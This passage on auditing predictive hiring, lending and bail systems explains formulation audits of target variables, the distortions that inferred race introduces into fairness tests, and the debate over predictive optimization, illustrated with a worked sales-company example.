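The auditor reports a violation if Λ rises above an upper limit, reports compliance if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise continues until the budget runs out. In the hiring example, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the true selection rates that best fit the results are 50% and 20% if there is a violation, and roughly 39% and 29% if there isn't. The results are about 100 times as likely under the first pair of rates, so Λ is about 4.6.

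The audits in their experiments were often inconclusive when the gap was close to the tolerance. Giving the auditor scores as well as decisions could greatly reduce the number of cases needed to compare average outcomes, but it did not reliably help with comparing true positive rates. Those comparisons also took more data, because they use only people whose label is positive. The auditor has to get those labels from somewhere other than the model.

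An auditor cannot identify a model's target from any of these outputs, because two models trained on different outcomes may rank people almost identically. Gerchick and colleagues recommend deeper access, such as a remote connection that lets auditors run any test without seeing the vendor's secrets. That would help explain how a model reaches its scores. But to learn who wrote the labels and what instructions they had, the auditor needs the data and the design documents, because even a full copy of the model would not include that information.

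### The steps of a formulation audit

Employees of a company can often get those documents. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how a company can audit its own systems before launch. The five stages are scoping, where auditors review the intended use and its likely effects; mapping, where they work out who is involved; collecting documents such as datasheets and model cards; testing; and reflection, where the company weighs the risks and plans its response. An output audit covers roughly the testing stage. Internal auditors have better access than outsiders but are less independent, since they report to the company whose product they are judging.

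The sequence below extends that approach to the target variable, using the methods from earlier sections. No standard prescribes it in this form.

| Step | Access needed | What an auditor can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the decision and the goal | Design documents and interviews with staff | Quote the company's public claims and its notices to candidates |
| Trace the target to the record behind it | Design documents and a sample of the labels | Report that the target is unknown |
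| Compare the training population with the people served | Data on both | Compare published dates, places and job types |
| Compare outcomes with a measure independent of the label | Scores, and an outside measurement of the same people | Calculate how much hidden error would overturn a finding |
| Retrain or re-rank with rival targets | Features and several recorded outcomes | Build a rough model from similar public data |
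| Ask who was consulted | Design documents and interviews with staff | Interview affected people directly |
| Report which conclusions depend on the target | Results of the other steps | Mark every finding that assumes the target is right |

Suppose the sales company hires an auditor. Before discussing the model, the auditor asks managers what they want from new staff, so that the managers do not simply describe the goal in terms of the model's target. The managers say they want people whom customers like and trust. A formulation record would already contain this answer.

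The auditor then traces a few labels to their source and finds that each one records whether an employee's monthly sales passed a threshold, and that managers assign the sales territories. In another vendor's tool, the label might record whether a recruiter decided to hire someone. That tool would predict whom the company would have hired in the past rather than who would do well in the job.

Next, the auditor compares the employees in the records with the people who apply. If almost every past employee had worked in sales but one applicant in ten never has, the model's scores for those applicants are guesses, and the error rates in the company's files do not apply to them.

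To get an independent measure, the auditor could send trained shoppers to visit employees and rate them without knowing their sales figures. The auditor would then compare people from different groups who have the same predicted score, as in the care-management study. Suppose shoppers rate 60% of group a and 76% of group b as capable. With 50 employees from each group, the margin of error on this 16-point difference is about 18 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 200 from each, the margin is about 9 points, and the auditor has good evidence that the score underrates group b. This check covers only people the company hired. To learn about rejected applicants, the company would have to give some of them a trial or a work test.

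An auditor can compare targets by retraining the model on another outcome, such as sales adjusted for territory, and changing nothing else. If retraining isn't possible, the auditor may be able to re-rank people by combining existing predictions with different weights.

The lender Upstart's agreement with civil rights groups shows what an audit can miss when it doesn't examine the choice of prediction target. The investigators ruled out the usual technical methods for making models fairer, partly because those methods use race to alter a model, which could raise legal problems. Instead, they trained models on different combinations of features. This took so long that Upstart had replaced its model before they finished, and the less discriminatory model they found also predicted somewhat less well. In their study of the whole modeling process, Black and colleagues think that a search beyond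 features might have found a better model sooner, but nobody tested this.

Finding out who was consulted can explain how a fault got in. The company's sales staff could have told the data scientists about the territories. An outside auditor can also ask the sales staff, without seeing the model.

The last step is to separate the findings by how much they depend on the choice of target. The selection rates of 50% and 20% are correct whatever the company should have predicted. The true positive rates show how often the model selects capable people only if sales figures identify those people, and the way managers hand out territories puts that in doubt. A claim that the gap in selection rates reflects a real difference in ability depends entirely on the target.

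The report should also name the cause precisely. When Black and colleagues asked their machine-learning students to explain why a system harmed some group, several teams answered "biased data" and proposed collecting more. A team studying a child-welfare tool blamed its crude racial categories without explaining how these could have caused the disparity. An explanation such as "Managers give group b the worst territories, so sales understate ability in that group" is more useful, because the company can see what to adjust. Auditors will find little software to help them with this. Most of the fairness work that the same researchers surveyed concerned statistical modeling, and little concerned problem formulation.

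### When auditors have to infer race

Auditors make measurements of their own, and these can be as faulty as a target variable. American lenders, for example, generally may not record an applicant's race except for mortgages, so regulators and companies infer it. A common method combines a surname with an address using Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose there are only two groups, 60% of people with a certain surname are Black, and a Black person is twice as likely as a White person to live in a certain area. Someone with that surname in that area is Black with probability (0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 75%. A later version of this method also uses first names. Analysts often give each person the most likely label and treat it as fact.

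Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this practice on about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They estimated how much higher each group's premiums were than those of White voters, first using self-reported race and then using inferred race.

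| Gap compared with White voters, dollars a month | Self-reported race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 2.655 | 3.421 |
| Black voters, adjusted for age and sex | 2.550 | 3.263 |
| Black voters, also adjusted for local income, poverty and unemployment | 1.736 | 2.272 |
| Hispanic voters | 3.546 | 3.323 |
| Asian voters | 2.041 | 1.765 |

An auditor who used inferred race would overstate the gap for Black voters by 29% and understate it for Asian voters by 14%.

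Of the people the method labeled Black, 73.9% described themselves as Black. But it correctly labeled only 65% of self-described Black voters, and labeled 32% of them White. These errors should shrink the measured gap, because they mix the groups. With the self-reported gaps, people labeled Black would pay on average only $2.08 more than self-described White voters, because many of them are White. People labeled White would pay $0.37 more, because some of them are Black or Hispanic. The gap between the two labeled groups would then be $2.084 − $0.372 = $1.712, well below the true $2.655.

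The estimate came out higher instead, because the mistakes were not random. The method relies on addresses, so it tends to assign people to the largest group in their area. Premiums also vary by area, so inferred race partly reflects differences in premiums between neighborhoods. Xin and colleagues found that the mistakes were still related to premiums after controlling for each area's racial make-up and economic conditions. Their data may exaggerate this effect, since the premiums varied only by age, sex and ZIP code, while a real insurer also considers factors such as driving record.

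They recommend treating tests based on inferred race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. They suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's self-reported race and run the comparison without sharing the race data with the insurer. A cheaper check is to ask a sample of customers for their race and see whether the estimated gap changes. This matters beyond lending because draft insurance rules in Colorado and guidance in New York also allow for the use of inferred race.

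### The case against predictive optimization

Some critics think that better audits will not be enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) use "predictive optimization" to mean systems in which an organization uses machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. Developers promise that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient, but Wang and colleagues argue that they fail by these standards.

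"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections to basing decisions about people on predictions of what they will do. Three concern how the problem is formulated. An accurate prediction need not lead to a good decision, since it does not show what an intervention would achieve. The target may differ from what the organization cares about, and the training data may come from different people or circumstances than those the model is used on. The other objections are that many social outcomes are hard to predict at all, that technical adjustments do not remove the causes of disparities between groups, that people have little chance to contest a decision, and that people change their behavior once they know what a system rewards.

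Good evidence supports the objection about predictability. Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams thousands of facts about several thousand American families and asked them to predict how the children would be doing at fifteen. The best models were only slightly better than a simple one with four variables. Newer methods might do somewhat better, but no method can use facts that the survey didn't record.

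Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for systems of this kind and examined eight in detail, including COMPAS, Allegheny County's child-welfare tool, HireVue's job assessments and Upstart's lending model. They concluded that the objections applied to all eight and that redesign would not easily overcome them. They chose the eight for their consequences, so the result does not show how often less consequential systems have the same faults. An objection can also apply to a system without being decisive. Every target differs somewhat from its construct, for example, and the seriousness of that objection depends on how large the difference is and for whom.

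They propose putting the burden of proof on developers. They turn the objections into questions that a developer should be able to answer, and that people affected by a system can use to challenge it. The questions cover what evidence there is that the predictions improve decisions, how the target differs from the real goal, whether the training data represent the people the system will be used to judge, how accurate the system is and for whom, how someone can appeal, and how people might respond to the system. A formulation audit would answer about half of these. The rest, such as how someone can appeal, concern how the organization uses the model.

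### Human decisions also have hidden targets

Defenders of these systems usually argue that the people who would otherwise make the decisions also have targets, and that nobody can inspect those targets. A recruiter who prefers "personable" applicants may be responding to an accent or a shared hobby without knowing it. The word may also mean different things to different recruiters, or to the same recruiter on different days.

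Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated the effects of inconsistency in judges' bail decisions in New York City. State law told the judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Yet they released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom a model rated most likely not to return. In a simulation, following the model's ranking could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. The researchers used differences in leniency between judges to deal with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants.

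Judges might have been pursuing some other aim, such as preventing violence, in which case a model that predicted only failure to appear would look better than it was. To test this choice of target, the researchers repeated the analysis with other outcomes, including violent crime, and still found improvements. But the law had settled the goal in this case, and courts record whether defendants return. An employer that wants personable staff has no legally defined goal and no comparable record of the outcome. The improvements also come from a simulation in which the model's ranking replaces the judges' decisions, whereas real judges can ignore a score.

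*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, makes a related argument. Proving that a person discriminated is hard, because people can hide their reasons or be unaware of them. With an algorithm, developers have to specify a target and assemble training data, and an investigator can examine both and test how the model treats different applicants. The paper adds that this works only if the law makes companies keep and disclose the relevant material.

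That condition narrows the disagreement. Local Law 144 does not require employers to disclose the target, so candidates in New York get little of the transparency that defenders promise. The defense is much stronger where auditors can see the target and the data. The two sides would still disagree about what to do when there is little evidence. Wang and colleagues would keep the system out of use until its developer supplies more. A defender can reply that this leaves the decision to people about whom we may know even less.

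It is fairest to ask the same questions about the model and the recruiters. An auditor could ask a company's recruiters to rate the same fifty applications twice, a month apart, and compare their ratings with the shoppers' ratings of the people the company hired. There are also alternatives to both the model and the recruiters. A company can use a short work test or a simple published rule, and a public program can sometimes serve everyone who qualifies.

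### When no available target is good enough

An auditor should sometimes advise an organization not to use any of the targets it has. The case for this is strongest when the evidence cannot rule out errors that would change the conclusion about fairness, and the organization cannot afford to narrow the range of possible errors.

Suppose the sales company records only sales, length of stay and managers' ratings. Sales depend on territory, and the company can't adjust for this because it kept no record of who worked where. Length of stay depends on whether people can live on commission in a bad month. The managers who give the ratings also assign the territories. Retraining the model on each outcome would not help much, because all three could understate the ability of the same group. If the company will not pay for mystery shoppers or customer surveys, the auditor cannot tell whether the model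 overlooks capable people in group b, or how many. The auditor should report that no available target supports ranking applicants for this job.

The same conclusion follows when outcome data exist only for people unlike those the system would serve, as in the celiac project, and nobody can collect the data for the right people. It may also follow when the people affected disagree about the goal and nobody has the authority to settle it. For example, if a university cannot agree whether a good student is one who gets high grades or one who gains the most from being there, it has no construct to check a target against.

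A doubtful score may still be good enough for picking a few extra people to interview, but not for rejecting people without an interview.

The company can still hire if the auditor rejects every target. It could give applicants a short sales exercise or draw lots among those who meet the basic requirements, and start keeping a record of territories. The auditor should say what new evidence would change the conclusion. With those records, sales adjusted for territory might be a usable target in a year or two.

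### Do auditors have any business judging goals?

A company could object that all this goes beyond an auditor's job, because its managers are responsible for deciding what kind of staff it wants and a statistician has no special authority on the matter. Also, if auditors could fail a company for having the wrong goal, results would depend on each auditor's values, and companies would look for auditors who shared their own.

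The best reply is that auditors can report a choice without making it. When financial auditors examine a company's estimate of how many customers will not pay, they check whether the assumptions are reasonable and properly disclosed, but they do not tell the company whom to sell to. Similarly, an auditor of the sales company can report that it wants staff whom customers trust but predicts sales, that this mismatch probably disadvantages group b, and that it would select different people if it predicted something else. The managers, a court or the public can then decide whether that is acceptable.

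This reply still leaves some judgment to the auditor, who has to choose which rival targets to test and what counts as an independent measure. Those choices affect the result. An auditor who compares sales only with length of stay may find no problem, while one who uses customer ratings may find a large one. As with a team choosing its own target, it helps to publish the list of choices before seeing any results. Auditing is also easier when the law states the goal, as it did for New York's judges, because the auditor can then compare the target with the law.

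Auditors who have no rules of this kind already reach broad conclusions. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Describing a tool's target would take less judgment than deciding whether the tool passes.

Employers in New York already have to tell candidates which qualities a tool assesses. As a small first step, New York could also require the published summary to name the outcome the vendor trained the tool to predict, and the jobs and years the records came from. A candidate told that a tool measures "communication skills" could then see, for example, that it was trained to predict sales.
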